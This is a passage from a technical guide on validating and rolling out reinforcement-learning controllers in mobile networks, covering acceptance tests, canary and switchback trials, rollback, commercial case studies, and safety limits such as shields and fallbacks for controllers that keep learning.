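The runs must also be independent. Thirty thousand simulations that reuse the same 150 days of traffic with different random numbers are closer to 150 tests than to 30,000. The calculation also assumes that the simulator's results are correct. If the simulated cell wakes in ten seconds and the real one takes three minutes, all 30,000 runs contain the same error, and adding more runs would not reveal it.

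### What the acceptance test should measure

A sandbox has one statistical advantage over a live trial because it can test the new controller and the present one on identical traffic. This removes most of the noise that arises in a live trial when chance gives each controller different viewers and connections. Yan and colleagues calculate that, because of this noise, it takes about two years of viewing on Puffer to distinguish reliably between two controllers that differ by 15 percent. Live comparison trials come later, during the staged release.

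Average scores can hide severe disruptions. *SafeLink-Agent* (2026) describes two versions of a safety check for a learned video controller on difficult satellite connections. The more adaptive version had a smaller share of severely disrupted sessions (11.0 percent, compared with 12.3 percent) but a lower average quality score (4,271, compared with 4,311). Choosing by the average alone would have favored the version with more severely disrupted sessions.

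Random scenarios may never include the combination of events that makes a controller fail, so testers should also search for it deliberately. *CCLab* (2026) trains an adversary that changes the available bandwidth to make a congestion controller perform badly. The adversary changes only the network, because false controller measurements might be unrealistic. This restriction also allows a fair comparison between learned and conventional controllers. Failures found this way show what can go wrong but not how often, so they should be counted separately from the results of random runs.

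Evidence that a sandbox matches the live network should come mostly from busy hours. For road-traffic signals, *Sim2Signal* (2026) found that the largest gaps between simulated and deployed performance tended to be on congested networks, although one of the most congested had a small gap. *Emulation vs Simulation* (2026) points out that simulators usually stop the clock while the controller computes, so a slow model suffers no penalty. This delay matters for an xApp, but not for a program that runs hourly. The paper recommends training in simulation and evaluating in emulation.

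### A written acceptance test for the cell-sleep program

The standards don't set pass marks, so the operator has to set its own, preferably before anyone sees a result. The numbers below are illustrative. A pass only allows the program to begin a staged release.

1. **Version.** The test applies to one frozen version of the program, in the compressed form that will run on the live network, and to one version of the simulator. A change to either requires a new test.

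2. **Random scenarios.** The program runs for 30,000 simulated sector-days. The traffic comes from 1,000 sectors that played no part in training, with one day from each of 30 different weeks.

3. **Special scenarios.** The program also runs 3,000 times in each of these conditions: a full stadium, a storm, a public holiday, the failure of a neighbouring site, and late or missing measurements. Clean results limit the failure rate in each condition to about 1 in 1,000, provided that the runs are different enough to count as independent. A separate team then spends two weeks searching for conditions that make the program fail.

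4. **Comparison.** The present sleep rule runs on the same traffic with the same random numbers. A failure is any hour in which download speed in the coverage cell drops below 20 Mbit/s with the new program but not with the present rule.

5. **KPIs.** The program must meet every limit in this table, relative to the present rule.

| KPI | On average | In the worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used | At least 3% lower | No higher in any sector |
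| Download speed | At most 1% lower | No lower in the slowest 1% of hours |
| Dropped calls | At most 2% more | At most 10% more in any special scenario |

6. **Fidelity.** The engineers run the replay test on four unused weeks, including the busiest of the year, and report the error for each KPI. To cover daytime sleep, they also put cells to sleep by hand in the afternoon, on a test network and then at a few quiet sites, with someone ready to wake them. They write down the simulator's prediction before each trial.

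7. **Refusal.** The operator refuses the program if any of the following is true:
   - It fails in any of the random or special scenarios.
   - It misses any limit in the table, however good the other results are.
   - The simulator's error for a KPI is larger than the margin by which the program passed. If the slowest hours average 23 Mbit/s against a floor of 20, for example, an error of 4 Mbit/s is too large.
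   - It puts cells to sleep in conditions for which there is no fidelity evidence, and the vendor can't restrict it to the others.
   - The adversarial search finds a failure that could plausibly occur on the live network and that the present rule would have avoided.
   - The engineers retrained it after a failed test and then tested it again on the same scenarios.

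## Releasing a model to the live network in stages

A program that has passed its acceptance test has still never controlled a real user's connection. A staged release hands over that control gradually, so an early mistake affects few people and engineers can undo it. For the cell-sleep program, the stages might look like this, with illustrative limits:

| Stage | Can reveal | Can't reveal | Move on when | Go back when |
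|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Missing or late inputs, slow answers, strange decisions | Any effect of those decisions | The program misses no decision in four weeks and proposes about as much sleep as in the sandbox | Inputs fail, or it proposes something outside its permitted range |
| Approved advice | What single actions do to users | Effects of rejected actions, or of many actions at once | Measured effects match the simulator's predictions | An approved action causes congestion that the simulator didn't predict |
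| Canary release | Effects of continuous control at a few sites | Rare events, effects of use across the network | A statistical test finds no rise in dropped calls | The test finds a rise, or any site becomes badly congested |
| Wider release | Problems with other equipment, terrain and traffic | Events that occur once a year | Results hold at each new size, and neighbouring sites are no worse off | Results get worse as the program's share of sites grows |
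| Full use | Storms, holidays, slow changes | How the network would have done without the program | (Last stage) | A KPI breaks its limit, or the network changes substantially |

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the program receives live measurements and makes decisions, which engineers record but do not apply while the old rule stays in control. This is an easy way to find faults in the connection between program and network, such as measurements that arrive too late to use or in different units from the training data. Engineers can also fully test a forecast's accuracy this way, because the true value arrives later whether or not anyone uses the forecast.

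Shadow running can't test a controller's actions in the same way. Suppose the program would put a capacity cell to sleep at 2 p.m. The old rule leaves the cell on, so no phones move to the coverage cell, and the program bases its next decision on 3 p.m. measurements from a network in which the cell stayed on. In a week it makes 168 hourly decisions for that cell, and none of them affects the network. If it tends to wake cells too late, shadow running won't show the congestion that follows. Bouton and colleagues had the same difficulty when they replayed live data, so they had to assume a worst case for congestion.

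The record is still useful for comparison with the sandbox. If the program put cells to sleep for 12 hours a day in the sandbox but proposes 17 hours on live data, the engineers should find out why before they let it act. Software that complies with 3GPP's specification should make this stage easy to arrange. According to ETSI's edition of the specification, the software must let the operator obtain a model's outputs and a confidence score for each decision, and the operator may choose not to act on the outputs.

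### Advice that an engineer approves

In the next stage, the program proposes each change and an engineer approves or rejects it. The approved changes provide the first real measurements of how afternoon sleep affects users. But they are a biased sample, because engineers approve the proposals that look safe. If 200 approved changes cause no trouble, that is weak evidence that the 50 rejected ones would have been safe.

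Engineers can learn more by carrying out a random half of the proposals they are willing to approve and comparing the results with the other half. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a production system records the probability of each logged action so that later training can correct for it. Here that probability is one half. The log now also includes afternoon sleep, which the old rule never tried, so engineers can apply importance weighting to it.

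This stage doesn't scale, however. If each sector needs four changes a day and each change takes 30 seconds to review, ten sectors need 20 minutes of review a day and 1,000 sectors need 33 hours. Reviewers with that many proposals would probably start approving them without looking. If an xApp acts every second, an engineer can't approve each action and can only approve the limits within which it acts.

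### How large a canary has to be

A canary release gives the program full control of a few cells while the rest keep the old rule. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried to warn them of gas.

Suppose that 0.5 percent of calls drop under the old rule and the operator wants to detect a rise to 0.6 percent. The number of calls needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

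where p₀ is 0.005 and p₁ is 0.006. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 provides an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is about 86,000 calls with the program and as many without it. If each of ten canary cells carries 1,000 calls a day, that takes about nine days. At 100 calls a day, it takes 12 weeks.

A larger comparison group shortens the trial without exposing more users. With 100 cells on the old rule, the canary needs only about 51,000 calls, or five days.

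However, the program may behave differently from the old rule only in hours that contain a fifth of the calls. If the rise to 0.6 percent is confined to those hours, the rate over all calls is 0.52 percent. Detecting a change this small takes about 2 million calls per group, or 200 days on the ten cells. If the engineers count only calls from the affected hours, they need 43 days. To find the matching hours in the comparison cells, they can keep running the program in shadow mode there and note when it would have put a cell to sleep.

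The formula also treats every call as independent, but some cells always drop more calls than others because of their terrain. Suppose cells' long-run drop rates typically differ from the average by 0.2 percentage points. The averages of two random groups of ten cells will typically differ by about 0.09 points, almost as much as the rise the operator is looking for. A longer trial won't shrink this gap, because the differences between cells are permanent. The engineers can either use more cells or compare each cell with its own earlier record, which the operator already has.

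### Checking every day

Engineers monitor dropped calls throughout a canary release, but an ordinary statistical test assumes that they will analyze the data only once. If the model has no effect and they test the accumulated data once a day at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten days is about 19 percent. They might also stop the test on the first day the results look good and miss a real problem.

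A sequential test lets engineers check the results repeatedly. One of the oldest, the sequential probability ratio test, keeps a running score of how much better a dropped-call rate of 0.6 percent explains the data than a rate of 0.5 percent. Each dropped call adds ln(0.006 ÷ 0.005), or 0.182, and each completed call subtracts about 0.001. If the score reaches 2.77, the engineers roll the program back. If it falls to −1.56, they accept that the rate has not risen to 0.6 percent. These limits keep the chance of a false alarm at about 5 percent and the chance of missing the rise at about 20 percent, however often the engineers check.

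With 10,000 calls a day, a day with 60 dropped calls adds 0.94 to the score, so three such days in a row trigger a rollback. A day with 50 dropped calls subtracts 0.89, and two such days in a row end the test in the program's favour. If the program is much worse than expected and 2 percent of calls drop, the score reaches its upper limit after about 1,000 calls, which takes about two and a half hours at the average rate.

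This version assumes that the canary cells' normal rate is exactly 0.5 percent, so a storm could trigger a false alarm. Testing the canary cells against comparison cells avoids this because the storm affects both groups. For ten equally spaced checks, the engineers can use an ordinary two-group test but require a p-value below about 1 percent at each check, instead of 5 percent, to keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5 percent.

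### When the comparison group is affected too

All these calculations assume that the program affects only the cells it controls, which is often false on a mobile network. When a capacity cell goes to sleep, some of its phones may connect to a neighbouring site that still uses the old rule.

Suppose average download speed is 40 Mbit/s everywhere before the canary starts. Afterwards, it is 37 at the canary sites and 38 at the neighbouring comparison sites, which have taken on extra phones. The comparison shows a loss of 1 Mbit/s, although the canary sites have lost 3. After a full release, every site would have its own sleeping cells and its neighbours' displaced phones, so the loss would be 5 if the two effects add up. The comparison can also overstate the loss, because a sleeping cell stops interfering with its neighbours' signals and speeds at the comparison sites may rise.

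*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) measured how large such errors can be at Netflix. The company had capped its video bitrates early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which cut its traffic by 25 percent in many countries and relieved congestion. Yet when the researchers capped a random share of sessions on a congested network, the capped sessions had 5 percent lower throughput than the others.

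To find out why, they used two very similar connections between Netflix and an internet provider, both congested every evening. For five days, they capped 95 percent of sessions on one and 5 percent on the other, about 14 million sessions in all. Within each connection, capped sessions again had about 5 percent lower throughput than uncapped ones. But capped sessions on the mostly capped connection had 12 percent higher throughput than uncapped sessions on the mostly uncapped one. Capping had delayed and shortened the evening congestion, so even the few uncapped sessions on the mostly capped connection had 16 percent higher throughput than uncapped sessions on the other.

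The researchers express the problem with two quantities:

measured effect = T(p) − C(p)

effect of full release = T(1) − C(0)

where p is the share of traffic under the new program, T the average result for that traffic and C the average for the rest. The two are equal if neither group's results depend on p. In a shared network they usually do, and a small canary measures only the first.

A canary can therefore reject a good program as well as accept a bad one. In a laboratory test, Spang and colleagues tried pacing, in which a sender spaces out its packets. In every mix of paced and unpaced connections, the paced ones had 50 percent lower throughput. When all connections used pacing, throughput was the same as when none did, and far fewer packets needed retransmission.

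#### Clustering cells

One remedy is to assign whole clusters of neighbouring sites to the program or the old rule, so that most displaced phones stay within their group. Engineers can use handover records to draw cluster boundaries that few phones cross. They can also exclude a ring of sites around each cluster from the analysis.

Grouping sites into clusters reduces statistical power, because 200 sites in 20 clusters are closer to 20 observations than to 200. A cluster that contains a stadium may also have no good match.

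#### Alternating by time

In a switchback experiment, the same area uses the new program in some periods and the old rule in others, in random order. Neighbouring cells therefore change together, and permanent differences between the cells cancel out.

Spang and colleagues tested the idea by alternating each day between data from their two connections, as if they had switched a single connection back and forth. The estimates were close to the true effects on every measure. A before-and-after comparison, with the change made between Thursday and Friday, gave wrong estimates for throughput and two other measures, probably because people watch more or different video at weekends.

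They recommend starting with one-day periods. Shorter periods provide more observations but increase the risk of carryover, where the effects of one period last into the next. The cell-sleep program could change over at 4 a.m., when there is little traffic to carry over. A program that keeps learning is harder to test this way, because what it learns in one period affects its behaviour in later ones.

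If the true rate of dropped calls in the ten-cell example also varies by 0.05 percentage points from day to day, detecting the rise from 0.5 to 0.6 percent takes about two weeks with the program and two weeks without it. This four-week total is about three times as long as the original nine days, but the result is much more trustworthy if the ten cells form a cluster of their own.

Before either kind of trial, the engineers should run the whole analysis with the old rule in both groups or both sets of days. If the analysis shows a difference, the comparison is faulty.

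### Wider release and full use

An operator might go from ten sites to 100 and then 1,000, with at least a full week at each size. Each step gives another measurement at a larger p. Spang and colleagues suggest checking whether the difference between the groups changes as p grows and whether the sites still on the old rule get better or worse. Either would be a sign of interference, although a holiday or a software update could cause the same changes.

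The new sites should differ from the first ones in equipment as well as traffic. In *AI-RAN gets real* (Blackman, 2026), the Korean operator SK Telecom says that scaling such features across networks with several vendors' equipment remains a challenge. A program that works with one vendor's radios may fail with another's, for example because those radios take longer to wake.

Once every site uses the program, the operator has nothing to compare it with. The operator could leave a few clusters of sites on the old rule for a year to see how the program affects service during storms and holidays. Leaving individual sites scattered among the others on the old rule wouldn't be enough. At Netflix, comparing capped and uncapped sessions was just as misleading when 95 percent of sessions were capped as when 5 percent were.

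### Rollback

A rollback requires a saved copy of the previous version. Bensalem and colleagues describe a store that keeps every version with its accuracy, security score and hardware needs. Each version has two numbers, and the first increases only after a substantial change, such as a new model design. An operator could require every stage when the first number increases and let smaller updates skip the approval stage. But even a small update can change a controller's decisions, so it should still go through shadow running and a canary.

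Restoring the old model is not enough, because the new one has changed the network. If engineers switch off the cell-sleep program at 5 p.m. while 300 cells are asleep, those cells stay asleep until something wakes them. The old rule might do so eventually, but Ericsson's baseline rule ran only from 1 to 7 a.m. The rollback therefore has to restore settings too:

1. Before the release, save the settings of every cell that the program can change.
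2. Log each change that the program makes, with the old and new values.
3. On rollback, block further commands from the program first, so that it can't undo the repair.
4. Wake the sleeping cells and restore the other settings from the log. Leave alone any setting that an engineer has changed since.
5. Start the old rule and check that dropped calls and download speeds return to normal.

3GPP's Release 19 suggests switching off a model that degrades a live network or going back to an earlier version that performed better, in either case without interrupting service. Avoiding an interruption is harder for a fast xApp than for a program that runs hourly. In Bensalem and colleagues' simulated system, changing the version means stopping one copy of the model and starting another, and requests wait in the meantime. An operator can avoid this wait by keeping the old version running beside the new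 one until the release is complete.

The engineers should rehearse the rollback during the canary, first at night and then in a busy hour, and time it from the alarm to the return of normal service. If waking the cells takes 20 minutes, users will have at least 20 minutes of poor service after every alarm, so the operator may want to set the alarm to trigger earlier. A rehearsal may also reveal an expired password or a saved version that no longer runs on the current software. The rehearsal is worth repeating after each major software update.

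### Two learned controllers in commercial use

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts a commercial release as well documented if there is evidence of what the learner controlled, how it reached production, what guardrails and fallbacks it had, and how its effects were measured. Few releases qualify, because many papers labelled "real-world" report only results from simulators or historical data.

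#### Microsoft Teams

*Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation*, Microsoft's paper on a controller for Teams video calls, covers most of that list. Every 60 milliseconds, the controller estimates how much data a connection can carry, and the estimate sets the audio and video quality. The researchers trained it by offline reinforcement learning on records of about a million real calls that had used a hand-written estimator. The reward included a prediction of audio quality derived from a model trained on emulated calls that people had rated. They also used an emulator to choose among candidate versions and compare training methods.

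Microsoft first ran the controller in shadow mode for a small group of users, then gradually extended it to larger groups. In the final two-week trial, Microsoft randomly assigned calls to the controller, which handled more than 25 million of them. The share of rated calls that users rated poor, which Microsoft had chosen beforehand as its main measure, fell from 1.80 to 1.60 percent, a relative drop of 11 percent (p = 0.022).

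That p-value is surprisingly weak for a trial of this size, probably because few users rate their calls. If the two groups were equal in size, it corresponds to only about 41,000 ratings in each. An operator that relies on customer complaints would also have few data points. Automatic quality scores exist for every call, so even the audio score's negligible rise of 0.0001 on a five-point scale was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.006.

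The gains were also much smaller than in the emulator, where the combined audio and video score rose by an average of 0.085 across 30 network conditions. In the live trial, the video score rose by only 0.002. The emulator may still have been accurate, because many of its conditions were difficult, with heavy packet loss or little capacity, whereas most real calls already had good quality. The new controller also made almost no difference on the emulator's fast, steady connections. An operator that wants to predict the average benefit from sandbox results should weight each condition by how common it is on the live network.

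The paper doesn't describe a fallback or the limits that would have stopped the release.

#### Ericsson's link adaptation

Ericsson sells a neural network that predicts radio conditions and chooses how densely to pack data into the signal. Bell Canada was the first operator to test it on a live network, in a trial announced in April 2025. Bell Canada reported up to 20 percent higher download throughput, according to Fierce Network's *Bell Canada tests Ericsson's AI-native link adaptation tech*.

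T-Mobile began its own trials that spring and extended them to Los Angeles, New York, New Jersey and Salt Lake City. Fierce Network's *T-Mobile fetes AI RAN innovation with Ericsson* gives the third quarter of 2026 as the target for commercial use. In May 2026, Ericsson (2026) reported that the feature carried close to 10 percent more data than the older rules in the same radio spectrum and raised download throughput by up to 15 percent. These results matched earlier tests in smaller areas. But the 15 percent figure describes the best cases, and Ericsson doesn't give the rate of dropped calls or explain how it chose the cells for comparison.

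Other operators have run their own trials instead of relying on T-Mobile's. On Optus's network in Australia, Ericsson reported throughput gains of more than 20 percent in medium to poor radio conditions. SoftBank (2026) tested the feature on its commercial network in Japan, with robustness and stability among its criteria. By September 2026, about 15 of Ericsson's customers were using or testing its AI features on live networks (Tomás, 2026, *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale*).

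Ericsson says the model tested at Optus uses reinforcement learning (RL). Demirel and colleagues, also at Ericsson, trained an RL agent for the same task entirely in a simulator, but Ericsson didn't explain in its T-Mobile announcement how it trained the commercial model. That model may well have been trained in a simulator too, but Ericsson would have to publish its training method to confirm this.

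## Limiting a model that keeps learning in service

After a release, the operator has to decide whether the controller should keep learning and, if so, where. All earlier tests and trials applied to one frozen version, so once the controller learns something new, it becomes a version that nobody has tested.

### Where the learning can happen

The simplest choice is to freeze the model. It then keeps the behaviour that passed the tests, and engineers can reproduce any mistake it makes. But a frozen model can't correct errors it learned in the sandbox. *Atlas* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2022) trained a controller in a simulator to meet a service-quality target of 0.9. The controller scored 0.905 in the simulator but 0.65 on a small real network, and without further learning its score stayed at about that level.

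Alternatively, the model can keep learning in a digital twin, and engineers copy an improved version to the live network from time to time. The model's exploration never affects users, and engineers have time to test each version before it takes control. However, the model learns the twin's errors.

A model that learns on the live network avoids the twin's errors, but its bad choices harm users, so it needs strict limits. For the cell-sleep program, a twin is probably the better place to learn, because an hourly controller collects live examples slowly and engineers can reproduce most traffic changes in the twin. Live learning is easier to justify when a simulator still doesn't match the network after careful tuning, as happened with Atlas.

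### Retraining in a twin

*TwinLoop* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the twin option on cars that send computing tasks to roadside servers. Each car's own RL agent decides whether to process a task on board or send it to one of 16 servers, and it gets a higher reward when the task finishes sooner. The researchers changed the conditions three times, for 1,000 seconds each. They first raised the number of cars from 45 to 65 and made the tasks heavier, then slowed half the servers by 50 to 70 percent, and finally restored the servers and made the tasks lighter.

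TwinLoop copies the current state into the twin, including the servers' backlogs, the cars' positions and every agent's parameters. The agents explore there for 500 simulated seconds, which takes about 20 real seconds. TwinLoop then copies the new parameters back to the cars, where the agents continue to learn. The table gives the average time to finish a task, in seconds.

| Method | More cars, heavier tasks | Slower servers | Restored servers, lighter tasks |
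|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 27.0 | 37.0 | 5.7 |
| Live learning only | 18.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Twin used once per change | 10.2 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Twin used twice per change | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.4 |
| Twin used four times per change | 9.7 | 12.2 | 4.7 |

The twin helped most right after a change. With slower servers, it barely improved the average, but using it once cut the 99th-percentile task time from 67 to 30 seconds. When conditions were easy, it made no useful difference.

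The frozen policy did badly even though it came from the end of the live-learning run and had already been trained through all three changes. Later training in easy conditions may have erased what it learned in the difficult ones. A frozen policy trained on a mixture of all three might have done much better, so this is a weak test of freezing.

Zhang and colleagues also tried reducing exploration on the live system to its minimum after each copy. The average times were 9.7, 11.0 and 4.6 seconds, about the same as with continued exploration. So an operator could probably get most of TwinLoop's benefit without much experimenting on users.

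The "physical" system was itself a simulation built with the same tools, so the twin had almost no error. A twin of a real network would have errors like the 7.81 decibels that remained in oneTwin's simulator after careful calibration. The researchers also assumed that they could copy the state of every agent at one instant, and they triggered the twin on a schedule. An operator would have to detect the change first, perhaps by measuring the distance between current load and the training data, as Vilà and colleagues did.

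### Limits on live learning

If the model does learn on the live network, engineers can limit it in several ways, which differ in what they guarantee.

| Limit | What it guarantees | What it only encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained RL | Nothing about any single hour | An average cost below the limit, once training has settled |
| Shield | No action that the rules forbid reaches the network | Proposals that need no correction |
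| Projection | Every action lies within the permitted set | Results close to those of the agent's own choice |
| Fallback | A trusted controller takes over after an alarm | An alarm before users notice a problem |

#### Constrained RL

Constrained RL gives the agent a cost to keep below a limit as well as a reward to maximize. Liu and colleagues used it in OnSlicing, where the reward is higher when a slice uses fewer resources. The cost is the fraction by which service falls short. A video slice that needs 30 frames a second and gets 20 has a cost of 0.33. The agent's task is to

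maximize the average reward, subject to average cost ≤ C

where C is the limit, set at 0.05 over a day. The usual method turns the limit into a price, λ, called the multiplier. The agent trains on r − λc, where r is the reward and c the cost, and after each batch of experience the multiplier changes to

λ_new = max(0, λ + ε(c̄ − C))

where c̄ is the average cost in that batch and ε the step size. If the cost is above the limit, λ rises and training puts more weight on service. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls and training puts more weight on savings. Engineers therefore don't have to guess a fixed penalty, as Ericsson's did for their cell-sleep agent.

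Suppose the cell-sleep agent learns this way. Its cost each hour is the fraction by which download speed in the coverage cell falls short of 20 Mbit/s, and the limit is 0.05. The multiplier starts at 2 and the step size is 10.

| Day | Service in the coverage cell | Average cost | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half speed for four hours | 0.083 | 2.33 |
| 2 | Half speed for three hours | 0.063 | 2.46 |
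| 3 | No service for one hour | 0.042 | 2.38 |
| 4 | No shortfall | 0 | 1.88 |

The average cost over the four days is 0.047, which satisfies the constraint, although users had seven hours at half speed and one hour with no service. The multiplier even fell after the day with the outage, because one lost hour in 24 gives a daily cost of only 0.042.

The same arithmetic applies to OnSlicing's results, because Liu and colleagues counted a violation only when a slice's total cost for the day exceeded the 5 percent limit. An hour without service would not have counted as a violation if the rest of the day went well.

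Engineers can give more weight to hours without service. If each counted as 10 instead of 1, the average for day 3 would be 0.42 and the multiplier would rise to 6.1. This would discourage outages more strongly but still not forbid them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* cites a finding that constrained methods typically meet their limits on average, and most reliably near the end of training. The method therefore offers the least protection early in training, when users need it most.

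#### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each action before it reaches the network and replaces forbidden ones, usually with a safe default. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that a shield works with any learning algorithm, because it depends only on the safety rules, a simplified model of the environment, and the agent's inputs and outputs. The drawback is that someone has to supply the model of the environment.

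The rules have to account for what could happen after the next moment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe only if the controller can stay in safe states from then on, whatever the environment does. Suppose the coverage cell must stay below 80 percent utilization, putting the capacity cell to sleep would add 15 percentage points, and demand can add at most 20 more in the time the capacity cell needs to wake. The shield should then allow sleep only when the coverage cell is below 45 percent. At 50 percent, the coverage cell would be at 65 right after the change, which is under the limit, but a sudden rise in demand could take it to 85 before the capacity cell was back.

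This guarantee depends on the 20-point figure. If a stadium empties and demand jumps by 40 points, the shield will have allowed an action that causes congestion. *SlicePlanner* (2026), a system for slicing Open RAN networks, therefore also checks the result after each action and reverses the action if necessary.

*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a shield instead of constrained RL because a limit that holds only on average is of little use when exceeding it once can damage equipment. Its agent periodically changes the network addresses in a water treatment plant so that attackers can't map the network, but a badly timed change could disturb the pumps and valves. The shield rejects any change that a twin predicts would push a tank level or the water's acidity outside its limits.

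In training, an agent without the shield caused up to 12 violations per episode at first and two or three later on, while the shielded agent caused none. In 50 test runs on a simulated plant, the shielded agent again had none, and the closest learned rival had five. The researchers acknowledge that 50 runs without a violation rule out only a violation rate above 5.8 percent per run.

#### Projection

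A shield that replaces a forbidden action with a default discards whatever was good about the agent's choice. Projection keeps as much of it as possible by picking the nearest permitted action:

a_safe = the permitted action a′ with the smallest ‖a′ − a‖

where a is the agent's choice and ‖a′ − a‖ is the distance between the two actions. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, use this formula for agents that control data-centre cooling.

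The nearest permitted action isn't necessarily the one that affects users least. Suppose three slices request 30, 20 and 10 blocks of radio capacity from a base station that has 50. The nearest permitted combination takes 3.3 blocks from each. The largest slice loses a ninth of its request and the smallest loses a third, which might break the smallest slice's service agreement. OnSlicing's agents had a similar problem when the researchers scaled down all requests in proportion.

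Zhang and colleagues warn that projection can reduce the agent's reward, so they recommend also testing candidate policies in a twin before deployment. Their best policy used 4.09 percent less energy than the usual rules and kept temperature and humidity within the agreed limits. They measured this saving only in a calibrated twin of a real data centre. The twin's average error in predicting the cooling plant's power was 1.86 percent, almost half the saving.

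#### Recording the right action

Shields and projection complicate learning because the network carries out a different action from the one the agent chose. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues describe a mistake that is easy to make here.

Suppose the cell-sleep agent proposes "sleep" with probability 0.9 and "on" with probability 0.1. It proposes sleep, the shield keeps the cell on, and the agent receives a penalty of −10. The training record should be "sleep, −10". If the software instead records the action the network carried out, the record becomes "on, −10". Training then makes "on", the safe default, less likely, so the agent proposes sleep more often and the shield has to block it more often.

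The mistake also distorts the training calculation. BALLAST uses PPO, which weights each example by the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This ratio should start at 1. If the software pairs the action "on" with the probability of 0.9 that belonged to "sleep", the ratio starts at 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11.

When a safe action replaces the one the model chose, engineers can store the safe action with the reward it earned and no penalty, according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey and benchmark. That entry correctly describes what happened on the network. This approach suits off-policy methods, which can learn from another controller's actions, better than on-policy methods such as PPO, which learn from their own. OnSlicing, which uses PPO, discards the steps in which its fallback was in control.

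Some checks do not evaluate the agent's action. When BALLAST detects faulty measurements, it alerts an operator and stores no training example, because a penalty would count against whatever action the agent happened to propose.

#### Fallback in unfamiliar conditions

A shield requires a model of which actions are dangerous. If engineers don't have one, they can still look for signs that the agent is in conditions it didn't train for, and hand control to a simpler program. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with two of the video controllers from the Puffer trial. Pensieve was the learned agent and the simpler BBA was the fallback. They compared three warning signs:

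- **Unfamiliar measurements.** A detector checks whether recent download speeds resemble those in the training data, and switches to BBA after three alarms in a row.
- **Disagreement about actions.** Five agents train on the same data from different random starting points. If they want to do different things, the conditions may be new to them.
- **Disagreement about value.** Five neural networks estimate the future reward from the current state, and a wide spread is a warning.

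The researchers used two sets of recorded mobile connections and four artificial sets, which gave 30 ways to train on one set and test on another. In these tests, Pensieve alone usually did worse than BBA, and sometimes worse than choosing the video quality at random. Each of the warning signs improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results.

Checking for unfamiliar measurements gave the best average result and the best worst-case result. It was also by far the fastest method to train, since the detector took less than eight seconds, while a single extra agent took about eight hours. Disagreement about actions did worse on average than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that agents can learn different but equally good policies, so they disagree even in familiar conditions and the alarm has to allow for some disagreement.

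Fallback can reduce performance. When the training and test data matched, Pensieve with any of the warning signs did better than BBA but worse than Pensieve alone, because false alarms triggered the fallback. A more sensitive alarm makes this loss larger.

The fallback takes over in the conditions that a continually learning agent has yet to learn, so the agent gains no experience of them and will trigger the alarm again the next time they occur. To avoid this, engineers can recreate those conditions in a digital twin and retrain the agent there.

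*A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger assurance. Its program switches between a learned policy and a fallback according to the learned policy's own estimates of future reward. The paper proves that if the fallback always reaches a given goal, the combination does too. But the combination could still cause problems before it reaches the goal, and an operator that uses its existing sleep rule as the fallback probably has no proof that the rule always reaches the goal.

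### Two systems that learned on a real test network

OnSlicing combines several of these limits. Its agents first imitate the rule-based controller offline, then learn on the testbed with constrained RL, and hand over to the rule-based controller for the rest of the day if

cost so far + μ + ησ ≥ T × C

where μ is the cost that the rule-based controller would be expected to add by the end of the day, σ the uncertainty of that forecast, η the engineers' degree of caution, T the number of decisions in a day and C the cost limit. With 96 decisions a day and a limit of 0.05, the day's allowance is 4.8. Suppose that the cost so far is 3, μ is 1 and σ is 0.5. With η at 1 the total is 4.5 and the agent stays in control. With η at 2 it is 5 and the fallback takes over.

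Liu and colleagues measured what this rule contributes by changing or removing it. The figures are averages over the whole learning period.

| Version | Violations | Resources used |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.06% | 29.1% |
| Switches only after the day's allowance is gone | 0.33% | 30.8% |
| Never switches | 2.94% | 29.6% |
| Switches on a forecast with large random errors | 1.03% | 52.9% |

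The version that never switches still had constrained RL and a head start from imitation, yet its violation rate was almost 50 times that of the full system. With the bad forecast in the last row, the system used about as many resources as the rule-based controller but, unlike that controller, broke some agreements. An operator should therefore test the forecast as carefully as the agent.

Atlas, from the same researchers, needs far less live experience. It sets a slice's resources once an hour, and its target is that at least 90 percent of an app's responses arrive within 300 milliseconds. The researchers first tuned seven simulator settings, such as signal loss and server delay, to bring simulated response times closer to measured ones. This reduced their measure of the mismatch by 81 percent. They then trained a controller in the tuned simulator.

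On the test network, which had one smartphone, Atlas learned only the remaining error:

predicted quality = simulator's prediction + learned correction

The correction comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can learn from few examples and estimates its own uncertainty. Atlas usually gives some preference to uncertain settings, because trying them is informative, but it caps this preference to reduce risk. After each live step, it also updates the multiplier 20 times using the corrected simulator, because updating it only from hourly live measurements would be too slow.

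The table compares 100 live steps of Atlas and three other methods with the best policy.

| Method | Extra resources used, in percentage points | Average shortfall in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.2 | 0.08 |
| DLDA, trained offline first | 8.8 | 0.54 |
| VirtualEdge, no offline training | 16.1 | 0.34 |
| Standard search, no offline training | 35.8 | 0.31 |

At one step an hour, 100 steps take about four days. OnSlicing's agents needed up to 100,000 decisions, though the tasks are not equally hard. Atlas assumes that one hour's settings don't affect the next hour, so it would not suit a cell-sleep agent whose decision at 4 p.m. causes congestion at 5 p.m.

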